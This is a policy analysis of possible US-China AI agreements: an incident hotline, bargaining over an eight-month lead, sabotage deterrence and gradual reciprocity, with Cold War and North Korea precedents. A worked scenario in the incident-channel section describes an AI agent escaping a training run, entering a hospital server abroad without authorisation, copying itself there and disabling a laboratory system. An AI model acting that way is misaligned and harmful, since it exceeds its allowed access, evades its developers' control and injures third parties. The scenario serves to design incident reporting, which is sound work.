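Journalists have compared the AI incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages. The two governments agreed on a direct line on 20 June 1963, and it was working by the end of August. Each side wrote in its own language, which avoided the hasty interpreting that phone calls would have required. Both used commercially available coding machines with one-time tapes, so neither had to show the other its secret codes. Operators tested the line every hour.

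Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. The Soviet navy could otherwise have taken them for an attack force.

The hotline let leaders explain themselves but set no rules. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement added rules for the two navies, whose ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. Under the agreement, crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and must signal their intentions when manoeuvring close by. The navies report incidents to each other through their attachés and meet every year to review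 them. The negotiators left out submerged submarines and dropped a Soviet proposal for fixed minimum distances, which the Americans would not accept.

Dangerous encounters became less common but didn't stop. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The yearly reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts broke down, probably in part because naval officers ran them with little publicity and both navies had sailors to protect.

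A and B could use features of both. Their leaders need a fast line for the rare emergency, and their technical staff need rules and regular meetings for everything else. Unlike a collision between ships, which both captains know about at once, an AI incident can go undetected. An AI agent can break into a hospital's network in B without anyone in B noticing, and A may not know either unless the developer tells it.

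A hotline also works only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. Beijing declined, although the equipment had been in place for years.

### Designing an incident channel

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that a likely trigger for the US–China channel would be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A and B can combine these suggestions by reporting any unauthorized access and acting faster when the harm is greater. Each state sets up a duty desk that technical staff run around the clock.

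| Level | What an AI agent from one state has done in the other | Who tells whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entered a computer without permission, with no known harm | Duty desk to duty desk | 24 hours |
| 2 | Caused serious harm, for example to a hospital, a bank or a power grid | Duty desk to duty desk, and each alerts a senior official | 1 hour |
| 3 | Affected nuclear command, missile warning or similarly critical systems | Leader to leader, while the desks exchange details | 15 minutes |

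Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks using AI. No government will give notice of its own attack, so the channel must also let each side ask questions. Either desk can ask whether an agent belongs to the other side, and the other desk must reply within an hour with "ours", "not ours" or "still checking". Each desk must acknowledge every message within 15 minutes, even during an unrelated dispute.

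A notice gives the time the incident began, the network addresses involved, the kind of computer the agent entered, whether the agent is still running, and what the sender has done to stop it. The sender can withhold the names of the developer and the model, how the developer trained it, and how the agent found its way in, unless the other side needs that last detail to stop the harm. The side that suffered the incident can withhold the extent of the damage. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

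Another reason to keep notices short is that they are less embarrassing to send, which encourages reporting. Suppose A's agent has entered a computer in B, and A would lose 2 points through embarrassment by telling B. If A stays silent and B finds the agent and takes it for an attack, A loses 10 points. If B has a 50 percent chance of finding the agent and then an even chance of misreading it, A loses an average of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 points by staying silent, so A should tell B. If B has only a 30 percent chance of finding it, the average loss is 1.5 points, and A keeps quiet. But if short, confidential notices cut the embarrassment to 1 point, A should tell B in both cases. The channel will work best for incidents that the other side would probably have noticed anyway.

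The time limits mean little until developers have to report incidents to their own government. Triolo thinks the United States and China would both first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both deadlines are much too slow for a channel with a one-hour limit. A and B should each require a report within two hours of discovery, and immediately for anything that might be level 3. They should also protect prompt reports from use in lawsuits, so that companies don't delay reporting while their lawyers consider the legal risk.

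The desks exchange a test message every day at varying times. Once a month, an unannounced drill should start with a developer calling its own government, because that call is the link most likely to fail. The staff of both desks meet once a year to review real incidents and drills, and the agreement should commit both governments to holding that meeting even if they suspend their other talks.

### Running an incident through it

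At 1:00 one morning, engineers at one of A's developers notice that an agent in a training run has reached the internet and logged in to a server belonging to a hospital group in B. They report this to A's duty desk at 2:30, within their two-hour limit. The desk finds no sign of harm and classes the incident as level 1, which gives it until 2:30 the next morning to notify B.

At 3:20 the engineers shut down the agent but find that it has already copied itself to the hospital server. At 4:00 the hospitals' laboratory system fails. B's security staff see traffic from A's network and suspect an attack. At 4:40 B's desk asks whether the agent is A's. A's desk matches the addresses with the report it already has, raises the incident to level 2 and answers "ours" at 5:10. It adds that a training accident caused the intrusion, that the original agent has stopped, and that at least one copy is still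 running. It sends the addresses to help B find the copy, but doesn't name the developer. B's staff remove the copy by 7:00.

Because of the channel, B spent only 70 minutes wondering whether it was under attack, when it might have spent days. Without a reporting rule, A's desk would have had to start by phoning all three developers in the middle of the night.

But the hospitals still lost their laboratory system, partly because of the level 1 deadline. A's desk knew about the intrusion 90 minutes before the failure but had no duty to hurry. The rules should assign level 2 to any agent that is still running. A would then have had to warn B by 3:30, which would have given the hospitals half an hour to disconnect the server.

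B may also doubt that it was an accident, since a government that had meant to attack could make the same claim. A notice should therefore not give the sender immunity. B can check parts of the notice, such as whether the traffic stopped when A said it did, and the staff can go through the rest at the yearly review.

### Whether easy items lead to harder ones

An easy first item can crowd out a harder one by giving leaders something else to announce, though many diplomats like to begin with one. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in Shenzhen that the two sides might want to pick something relatively easy, which can also "build more mutual trust". He was talking about farm trade, in contrast to AI and chips. The trade board that the two countries announced in May first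 met on 13 November, while the AI channel was still not operating.

The Cold War record supports both sides of the argument. The 1963 test ban followed the hotline agreement by less than seven weeks, but fear left over from the missile crisis probably did more to produce both agreements than the hotline did to produce the test ban. The test ban is also the best example of an easier item replacing a harder one. It ended the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, which removed much of the pressure for a complete ban. Both superpowers then carried out more tests underground than they had carried out in total before the treaty.

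Trust also depends on what an agreement reveals about the parties. A learns very little about B when B agrees to a channel that requires no sacrifice and leaves the balance of power unchanged. Those qualities make the channel easy to agree on, but they also mean that an exploiter would sign up as well as a cooperator. A learns more if B reports an embarrassing accident that A would probably never have discovered, because an exploiter would be tempted to hide it.

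An incident channel is still the best opening for A and B, because it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even if nothing else follows. But the governments shouldn't count it as progress towards restraint until they have used it for something awkward. To make it harder to stop at the channel, they could set a date in the same text for discussing a more demanding second item, and have each desk publish how many notices it sent and how many arrived late.

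## Bargaining between a leader and a follower

An incident channel places the same obligations on A and B, and the burden is roughly equal. The burden of restraint is harder to divide evenly because A's best models are eight months ahead of B's. A limit with the same terms for both can preserve, shrink or eliminate A's lead.

### What equal terms do to an eight-month lead

Assume that each state normally makes one month of progress every month, so B will reach A's present level in eight months. If both stop for six months and then resume, A is still eight months ahead. If both accept a ceiling at A's present level, A has to stop at once while B continues, and B catches up after eight months. If A works at half speed for a year while B works at full speed, A makes six months of progress and B makes 12, so the lead falls to two months. In general, the lead after *t* months is 8 + (*a* − *b*)*t*,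 where *a* and *b* are the speeds of A and B, and 1 is full speed.

This arithmetic counts every month as the same amount of progress, but the pace of progress varies. If both states work at half speed, the formula still gives a lead of eight months, but B now needs 16 months to reach A's current level. A's envoy could truthfully say that the lead hasn't changed, while B's envoy could truthfully say that it has doubled. If AI increasingly builds its own successors, an eight-month lead may also come to mean a much larger gap between models than it does today. The two sides would do better to define limits by things they can measure, such as scores on agreed tests or the computing power used in training.

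Copying further complicates the calculations. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the Americans, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without the advantages of following closely. Much of the difference comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Followers can also steal models, or wait until training data becomes cheap. The estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which calculates that America's top labs have about 16 times as much computing power as China's. That should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts it in half. ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce.

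If B relies on copying, its speed depends on A's. Suppose half of B's normal speed comes from copying A. When A drops to half speed, B has less to copy and falls to three-quarters speed. Over a year B then makes nine months of progress to A's six, which leaves A five months ahead, instead of the two it would be if B had kept its full speed. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down by itself without losing its lead. If that is right, China has less bargaining power, because the Americans need its consent less. But B could catch up in a day by stealing a finished model, even during a freeze, so A will want better security in its labs before it agrees to anything.

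### Four formulas

The table applies four possible deals to A and B for a year, ignoring copying.

| Formula | Example | Lead after a year | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal freeze | Both stop | 8 months | A, unless B would otherwise have fallen further behind |
| Common ceiling | Neither goes beyond A's present level | None | B |
| Fixed ratio | A works at half speed and B at three-fifths of A's speed | 10.4 months | A at this ratio, but it depends on the number and on what the parties count |
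| Restraint in exchange for benefits | B stops, A works at half speed and pays B in chips, money or access to its models | 14 months | A in power, B in income if A delivers |

The parties can adjust each formula. If they set the ceiling four months above A's present level, A stops after four months and B after 12. A keeps some lead for a year, after which B can count on parity. Both may find that easier to accept than a freeze or an immediate ceiling.

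*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. If the paper is right about China, a freeze or an unequal ratio would need an end date. Japan accepted second place in 1922, but only for a time.

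### The Washington ratios

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington in November 1921 by naming the warships he wanted the United States, Britain and Japan to scrap. The treaty that followed in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000 (a ratio of 5:5:3), while France and Italy were allowed 175,000 each.

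Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American total. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and learned that Japan would settle for 60 percent if it had to, so Hughes held firm. In return for Japan accepting 60 percent, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for them to attack Japan. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the head of the Japanese delegation, also thought that without a treaty his country would lose a building race against the much richer United States and probably end up with less than 60 percent.

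Other Japanese admirals saw the ratio as a humiliation, and their view gained support. Competition also moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, until a second treaty covered them in 1930. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and was free of the limits two years later.

Battleships suited a ratio because they took years to build and anyone could count them. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but a ratio of chips would have a very different effect from a ratio of speeds. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so the Institute for Progress's figures imply that each doubling adds a little over three months to the leader's lead, if all doublings add the same amount. A 5:3 ratio in computing power would then give the leader a lead of about two and a half months. Japanese admirals resented that ratio, but it would be a very good offer to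 a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power.

### Controls first or disarmament first

A and B will also argue about who takes the first risk. The United States and the Soviet Union had this argument in 1946, when only the Americans had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from the uranium mines onwards, and license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out enforcement.

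The Americans had good reasons to want controls first. The bomb offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, and a ban without inspection would bind only governments that meant to obey it. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, it would also have little to offer in exchange for the right to inspect a closed country.

The Soviet case was also reasonable. Under Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would learn where Soviet uranium and factories were, and the Soviet bomb programme would stop, while the Americans kept their bombs for an unspecified period. Even after the United States disarmed, its scientists would know how to make more. America's friends had a majority in the UN, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose every important vote. The United States also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

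The commission endorsed the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin had begun a crash programme a year before the talks, so he might have rejected any version of the plan. Still, Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union, as the follower, to trust the United States during a transition with no set end. If A asks B to open its labs before A slows down, A should at least say when its own obligations begin.

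### Whether export controls give the leader leverage

Many Americans think their government should widen America's lead in AI over China before it bargains seriously. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and claims that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want a longer lead, to allow more time for managing risks and to increase American leverage. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the controls it recommends.

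According to The Indian Express, one of Amodei's conditions on China is that American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese ones are free to advance. He also wants Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against smuggling and the renting of chips abroad, and stop theft and unauthorized distillation. He thinks widening the American lead over the next three to five years could make it easier to negotiate limits later. Meanwhile, the two governments could start with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. In November, Amodei still wanted to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

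Controls can create leverage even if A never lifts them. If they slow B to three-quarters speed while A continues at full speed, A's lead grows from eight months to 11 after a year and 14 after two, so B should prefer a freeze now to carrying on. Katō reasoned similarly. But B can see that A gains by delaying talks until the lead is 14 months, when A will need a deal less. Amodei's timetable invites this suspicion. It also fits poorly with his warning that AI agents could do enormous damage within six to 12 months, although his narrow deals could come sooner.

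Controls also work as a bargaining concession only if A is willing to relax them. If A is "holding the line", it cannot offer what B probably wants most. Congress may further limit what the president can offer. According to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*, three House committee chairmen asked on 12 November for four AI and chip-control bills to be included in the annual defence law. A president could not trade away a requirement set by statute as easily as a regulation.

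Four days later, and three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls itself. Under the new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China or other listed countries more than a set amount of computing power. TechCrunch estimates that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide this access have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report what they receive.

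The rule could matter a great deal to Chinese developers. Remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

The next day, China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, but it also asked for consultation. In July Xi had already criticized "placing one country's security over that of others", and a social media account linked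 to the state broadcaster later warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China, according to a column in The Korea Times. The column calls for keeping AI safety separate from the economic contest, which is the opposite of using chips as leverage.

The rule did not stop the two governments from discussing AI at the Shenzhen meeting. That is weak evidence about how talks on harder subjects would go, since neither leader was being asked to slow down. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said afterwards that American labs needed to keep their lead, and that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy because it was building up its own chip industry. As that industry grows, American chips will give Washington less leverage. Bessent thinks China is many years behind, and Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing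 power as Nvidia in 2026.

If Chan is right that a shortage of computing power makes Chinese companies less worried about runaway self-improvement, chip controls that prolong the shortage may also weaken the fear that would make China want a deal.

A would do better to offer B rented computing power than chips. A can cut off access to a data centre in a third country if B breaks its word, whereas it cannot recall chips it has shipped. B would dislike the dependence but would still receive something valuable. Washington has just restricted this kind of access, but it says it will consider licences case by case, so it could offer some in a negotiation. It would have to say beforehand which commitments would earn them.

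### Sabotage as deterrence

The commitment problem gives B a reason to attack early, while it can still do enough damage to matter. This gives B some leverage of its own, because A has to weigh the risk of sabotage against the benefits of continuing to race.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), tries to turn this danger into a source of stability. It calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none makes the attempt. A rival could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre or its power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The paper argues that states are already in roughly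 this position. It recommends that governments make it safer by telling one another how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities, and giving rivals some view of their projects.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as intended. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that B may not be able to tell when A is close to a decisive advantage, so it could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. It is also unclear what counts as an aggressive bid, since A could describe almost any training run as ordinary commercial work.

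Sabotage may also only delay A. The Stuxnet computer worm is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. If B sets A back by three months, the lead drops from eight months to five, and B has to do it again. A would probably respond by hiding and spreading out its data centres, which would make any later inspection harder.

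The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because neither side can gain by striking first, but a state that relies on sabotage has to strike first or give up. If B bombs a data centre, A may treat it as the start of a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply, fairly, that states can sabotage each other whether or not anyone recommends it. That is a good reason to agree on limits, but it does little to show that the threat alone would keep the peace.

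The terms of a deal also affect who is tempted to attack. If A's lead keeps growing, B has a reason to strike while it can. A common ceiling removes that reason but may tempt A to strike before its lead disappears. An equal freeze gives both sides less reason to attack, as long as it lasts.

A and B could also promise not to attack each other's large data centres while both keep to the deal. India and Pakistan made a similar promise about their nuclear facilities in 1988, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, even in years when they came close to war. A list of data centres could help a rival choose targets, but it would add little to what the rival already knew, because large data centres are hard to hide from satellites.

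## Setting the order and size of the steps

Suppose A and B agree to a five-month pause. If B secretly keeps training for all five months while A stops, A's lead shrinks from eight months to three. If A cheats instead, its lead grows to 13 months. But if they pause for half a month at a time, and begin each pause only after both have kept the last, cheating can shift the lead by only half a month before the other side stops cooperating.

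The economist Thomas Schelling explained why small steps help in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, two people each promise to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does the same. Whoever gives second will be tempted to keep the money, so neither wants to give first. If they divide their gifts into many small contributions, each risks only one at a time.

### Ten steps instead of one

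Suppose two sides, A and B, each gain 12 points if both fully comply with a deal, plus 1 more from cooperation that continues afterward. A side that cheats on the whole deal while the other complies gains 20. If both are due to carry out the whole deal in one step, A would gain 20 by cheating and 12 + 1 = 13 by complying, so it cheats. B has the same incentive, so there is no deal.

Now they divide the deal into ten equal steps, and each side stops for good if the other cheats. Cheating on a step is worth 2 and brings nothing afterwards. Complying is worth 1.2 immediately, plus 1.2 for each remaining step and 1 for later cooperation. For A, complying is therefore worth 10 × 1.2 + 1 = 13 at the first step, 1.2 + 1.2 + 1 = 3.4 at the ninth, and 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 at the tenth. Complying is better than cheating at every step, but only by 0.2 at the last.

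The whole scheme depends on that final 1. Without it, complying at the tenth step is worth only 1.2, so both sides cheat there and (we assume) get nothing. Both can foresee this at the ninth step, where complying brings 1.2 and nothing afterward, while cheating brings 2. So they cheat at the ninth step too, then at the eighth, and so on back to the first.

If later cooperation is worth *V* and there are *n* equal steps, the last step holds only if 12/*n* + *V* > 20/*n*, or *V* > 8/*n*. With *V* at 1, the parties need at least nine steps. With *V* at 0.5 they need at least 17, and with *V* at 0 no number of steps is enough.

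The steps can differ in size. Three are enough if they contain 58, 30 and 12 percent of the deal, because A then compares 11.6 with 13 at the first step, 6 with 6.04 at the second, and 2.4 with 2.44 at the third. The last step has to be the smallest because a side that cheats at that point has the least to lose.

The scheme fails if one step is decisive and can't be divided. Suppose cheating on the sixth of the original ten steps would win the whole contest, and that this is worth 20. Complying at that point brings at most 7, from five steps and the final point. Both sides expect the sixth step to fail, so the fifth fails too, and so on back to the first. Putting the decisive step first doesn't help, because complying is then worth only 13.

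An exchange of finished AI models could be a step of this kind, since a side either has the file or doesn't. Chung (2010), in *Smaller Exchanges, Larger Regimes*, points out that people can often divide the rights to a thing when they cannot divide the thing itself. Parents, for example, can split a child's time. A could let B use a model for a month at a time on computers that A controls, without giving B the file.

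Chung also argues that small units are not enough on their own, and that a treaty should link them so that a breach in one area leads to losses in others. For example, under World Trade Organization rules, a country harmed by a breach in one area of trade can sometimes retaliate in another. Links like these raise *V*. Investments that depend on the deal can also raise it, and Chisik (1998) uses such investments to explain why countries reduce trade barriers gradually. As companies specialize for a foreign market, both countries would lose more by breaking the agreement, so their governments can safely go further. An AI pause may instead become harder to sustain, since in Gan's model the temptation to restart grows as chips accumulate. A and B would therefore need other benefits that grow over time.

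### Concessions that neither side can take back

The ten steps also work differently if the parties cannot undo them. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. A player who catches the other cheating can refuse to make new concessions but cannot withdraw past ones. The players therefore cannot go straight to full cooperation, because neither would have anything left to withhold.

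In one example, full cooperation is a level of 1, and each player values the next period 80 percent as much as the present one. The best the players can do is start at 0.4, rise to 0.5 and then about 0.56, and continue in ever smaller steps towards 0.8, which they never quite reach. Close to full cooperation, another joint step brings hardly any extra benefit, but a player still saves a good deal by not taking it. More patient players get closer to 1. If each step instead stays equally valuable up to the maximum, sufficiently patient players can approach full cooperation, while less patient ones do not cooperate at all.

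Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as an application, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild. The model gives A and B a reason to take larger steps when pausing training than when disclosing secrets. A developer can resume a paused training run from a saved copy, so a victim of cheating can respond by restarting as well as by refusing the next step. But once A has shown B a training method, A can't take it back.

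### Small stakes when trust is low

So far each side has known what the other would gain by cheating, but in practice A may not know whether B is a cooperator or an exploiter. Suppose there are ten steps, a side that complies while the other cheats loses 1 at that step, and an exploiter cheats at the first opportunity. If A believes B is a cooperator with probability *p*, complying at the first step is worth 13*p* − (1 − *p*) and cheating is worth 2*p*, so complying is better once *p* exceeds 1/12. With 100 steps, A would lose only 0.1 if B cheated and could gain only 0.2 by cheating, and the threshold drops below 1 percent.

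Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* reaches a similar result with a more careful model. Two partners who are unsure of each other choose both the stakes of their relationship and whether to cooperate. In the best outcomes, they generally start with low stakes and raise them over time. This way, good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first, and exploiters reveal themselves quickly.

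A patient exploiter might behave well until the stakes are high. *Starting Small*, which reports an experiment with a twice-played prisoner's dilemma, therefore recommends making the second round larger than the first, but not so much larger that an exploiter would cooperate in the first just to reach it. People may also be slower to trust than these models predict, as Yoder and Haynes found in their own experiment.

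A and B should put their largest steps in the middle. They should begin with a small step because trust is low, and finish with one because either side might cheat at the end.

### Who moves first

If one side moves first at each step, the other can take the benefit and give nothing back, so going first suits a side that can absorb the loss. A could lose half a month of its lead and still be seven and a half months ahead, so it can go first more safely than B. But A's legislature may object if A always goes first, so the two could take turns. In Lockwood and Thomas's model, players who take turns can't do better than players who move together, but the difference nearly disappears when both are very patient. If both sides are that patient, the order may matter mostly because it affects who bears the risk and how leaders explain it at home.

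When both sides act at the same time, neither is exposed for long. This works for steps that both can take at an agreed hour, such as stopping a training run, if the evidence from each side arrives at about the same time. If side A's data centres can be checked in a day and side B's take three weeks, A has in effect moved first.

In the third arrangement, an outsider holds both concessions until each is confirmed, much as Algeria's central bank held Iran's money in 1981. This protects both sides but takes longer and requires an outsider both trust. The outsider can hold the payment for a pause, but not the pause itself.

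### Osgood's plan

All three arrangements require an agreement. The psychologist Charles Osgood wanted rivals to be able to start without one. He called his plan Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT, and set it out in a book in 1962. Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, describes how it works:

- A government announces clearly that it is adopting a more peaceful policy.
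- It makes a concession on its own, large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger its own security.
- It invites the rival to respond but doesn't demand anything specific, because a tense rival would probably think any demand excessive.
- If the rival responds, the next concession is somewhat larger. If it doesn't, the government continues with small ones anyway, so that the change of policy becomes hard to deny.
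- If the rival does something hostile, the government responds firmly enough not to look weak, but leaves room to continue.

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed laboratory experiments on Osgood's plan in 1978 and found broad support for it. One worry was that a rival who moves second can exploit the first concession. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, tested this with 96 subjects, who played three blocks of ten rounds against a simulated opponent. In the first block, the opponent cooperated half the time. In the second, it either continued to do so or followed Osgood's plan, announcing its conciliatory moves, carrying them out and sometimes retaliating. In the third, it always cooperated.

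Subjects who faced Osgood's plan cooperated more, whether they chose before, after or at the same time as the opponent. The difference lasted through the third block, when the opponent no longer retaliated. In a related experiment, some subjects received a note saying, in effect, "I will cooperate", and others a note saying "If you cooperate, I will". The unconditional note produced more cooperation, but both produced more than no note.

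These results support Osgood's idea that a rival may respond better to an unconditional concession than to a conditional offer. But the subjects were playing for points, and nobody would call them traitors for cooperating. The opponent also always followed its script, while a president who gets nothing back for a year may lose an election or change course.

### Whether the 1963 thaw supports it

The most famous test outside the laboratory began on 10 June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The Soviet Union stopped jamming American radio so that its citizens could hear the speech, and printed the full text in its main newspapers. The hotline agreement came ten days after the speech. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial test ban on 25 July and signed it on 5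 August, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In the following months, Bunn writes, both superpowers announced cuts in military spending and in the production of bomb material, as well as modest troop withdrawals in Europe. They consulted informally but did not negotiate the details or verify the results. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

An article from Harvard's Belfer Center claims that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood's *Just GRIT and Bear It* credits Osgood's approach with helping Kennedy, and later George H. W. Bush, advance arms control.

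The timing of the test ban is weaker evidence for Osgood's plan than it seems. Time's *FOREIGN RELATIONS*, a report published that month, notes that Kennedy used the same speech to announce that these three countries would hold test-ban talks in Moscow in July. Khrushchev had therefore agreed to talks before he could respond to the speech. In April, Soviet negotiators had also accepted the idea of a hotline. Both leaders were still shaken by the missile crisis, and the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests only months earlier, so it gave up fairly little by stopping. The later cuts fit Osgood's plan better because no treaty required them, but they were small. The episode suggests that announced restraint can speed up an improvement both sides already want, but it doesn't show that restraint can start one.

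Later cases point the same way. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, compare three American and Soviet initiatives:

| Initiative | What the rival did | What probably mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 | The United States carried out more than 20 tests over the next 19 months | Washington thought he had just finished his own tests, and he went public a day after writing to Reagan |
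| Bush withdrew and cut short-range nuclear weapons in September 1991 | Gorbachev announced similar cuts within seven days | Relations were good, both sides were finishing their modernization programmes, and Bush briefed Gorbachev first |
| Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 | The Soviet Union negotiated a ban, which states signed in 1972 | Nixon had little use for the weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks openly |

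The third case turned out worse than it looks in the table, because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. A rival can respond to a concession by signing a treaty and still violate it.

Bidgood and Revill suggest that governments hoping for a response choose measures that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. Osgood wanted concessions too small to endanger security, but a step that small may sacrifice too little to be convincing. Timing may help. If A's developers stop training the day after they finish their largest run, B will probably react as Reagan did when he said of the Soviets that "they don't have any more to do". A two-week stop in the middle of a run would be a bigger sacrifice and just as easy to end. A should also tell B privately beforehand, so that the announcement doesn't look like a publicity stunt.

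### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994 to stop North Korea from producing plutonium for bombs at its Yongbyon site. North Korea took the first major step within about a month, when it froze its working reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors still under construction, and allowed inspectors to monitor the freeze. The United States arranged for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and promised that an international consortium would build two new reactors, of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003.

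The hardest steps came last. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past plutonium production until much of the work on the new reactors was complete. It would then receive the reactors' key nuclear parts, and would finish dismantling its old facilities only when the second new reactor was ready.

The United States could stop future oil deliveries but couldn't recover oil that North Korea had burned. North Korea could restart its working reactor within months, and it still had about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing enough plutonium for several bombs. But the two unfinished reactors decayed until they were probably beyond repair, so part of the freeze became permanent, though no one had planned that.

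The order failed because both sides were waiting for a final exchange that was far off and kept being delayed. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress weeks after the signing, oil shipments often arrived late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The framework provided no smaller response to suspected cheating outside Yongbyon, and the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. By January 2003, North Korea had expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

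Still, Yongbyon produced no new plutonium for eight years. For a deal between two governments that barely spoke, that was worth having.

### The Six-Party Talks

China, Japan, Russia, South Korea, North Korea and the United States began talks in Beijing in August 2003. In September 2005, North Korea agreed in principle to give up its nuclear weapons, and the six countries adopted the rule "commitment for commitment, action for action". That same month the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, which led to a freeze on about $25 million in North Korean accounts. North Korea stayed away from the talks for over a year and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

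Two agreements in 2007 turned the rule into steps:

1. North Korea shut down Yongbyon in July, after it got the $25 million back, and received 50,000 tons of fuel oil.
2. It began disabling the site in November in return for up to 950,000 more tons of oil or equivalent aid. It also promised a "complete and correct" declaration of its nuclear programmes by the end of the year.
3. It delivered the declaration in June 2008, six months late, and blew up the reactor's cooling tower the next day. The United States lifted some trade restrictions and began the process of removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

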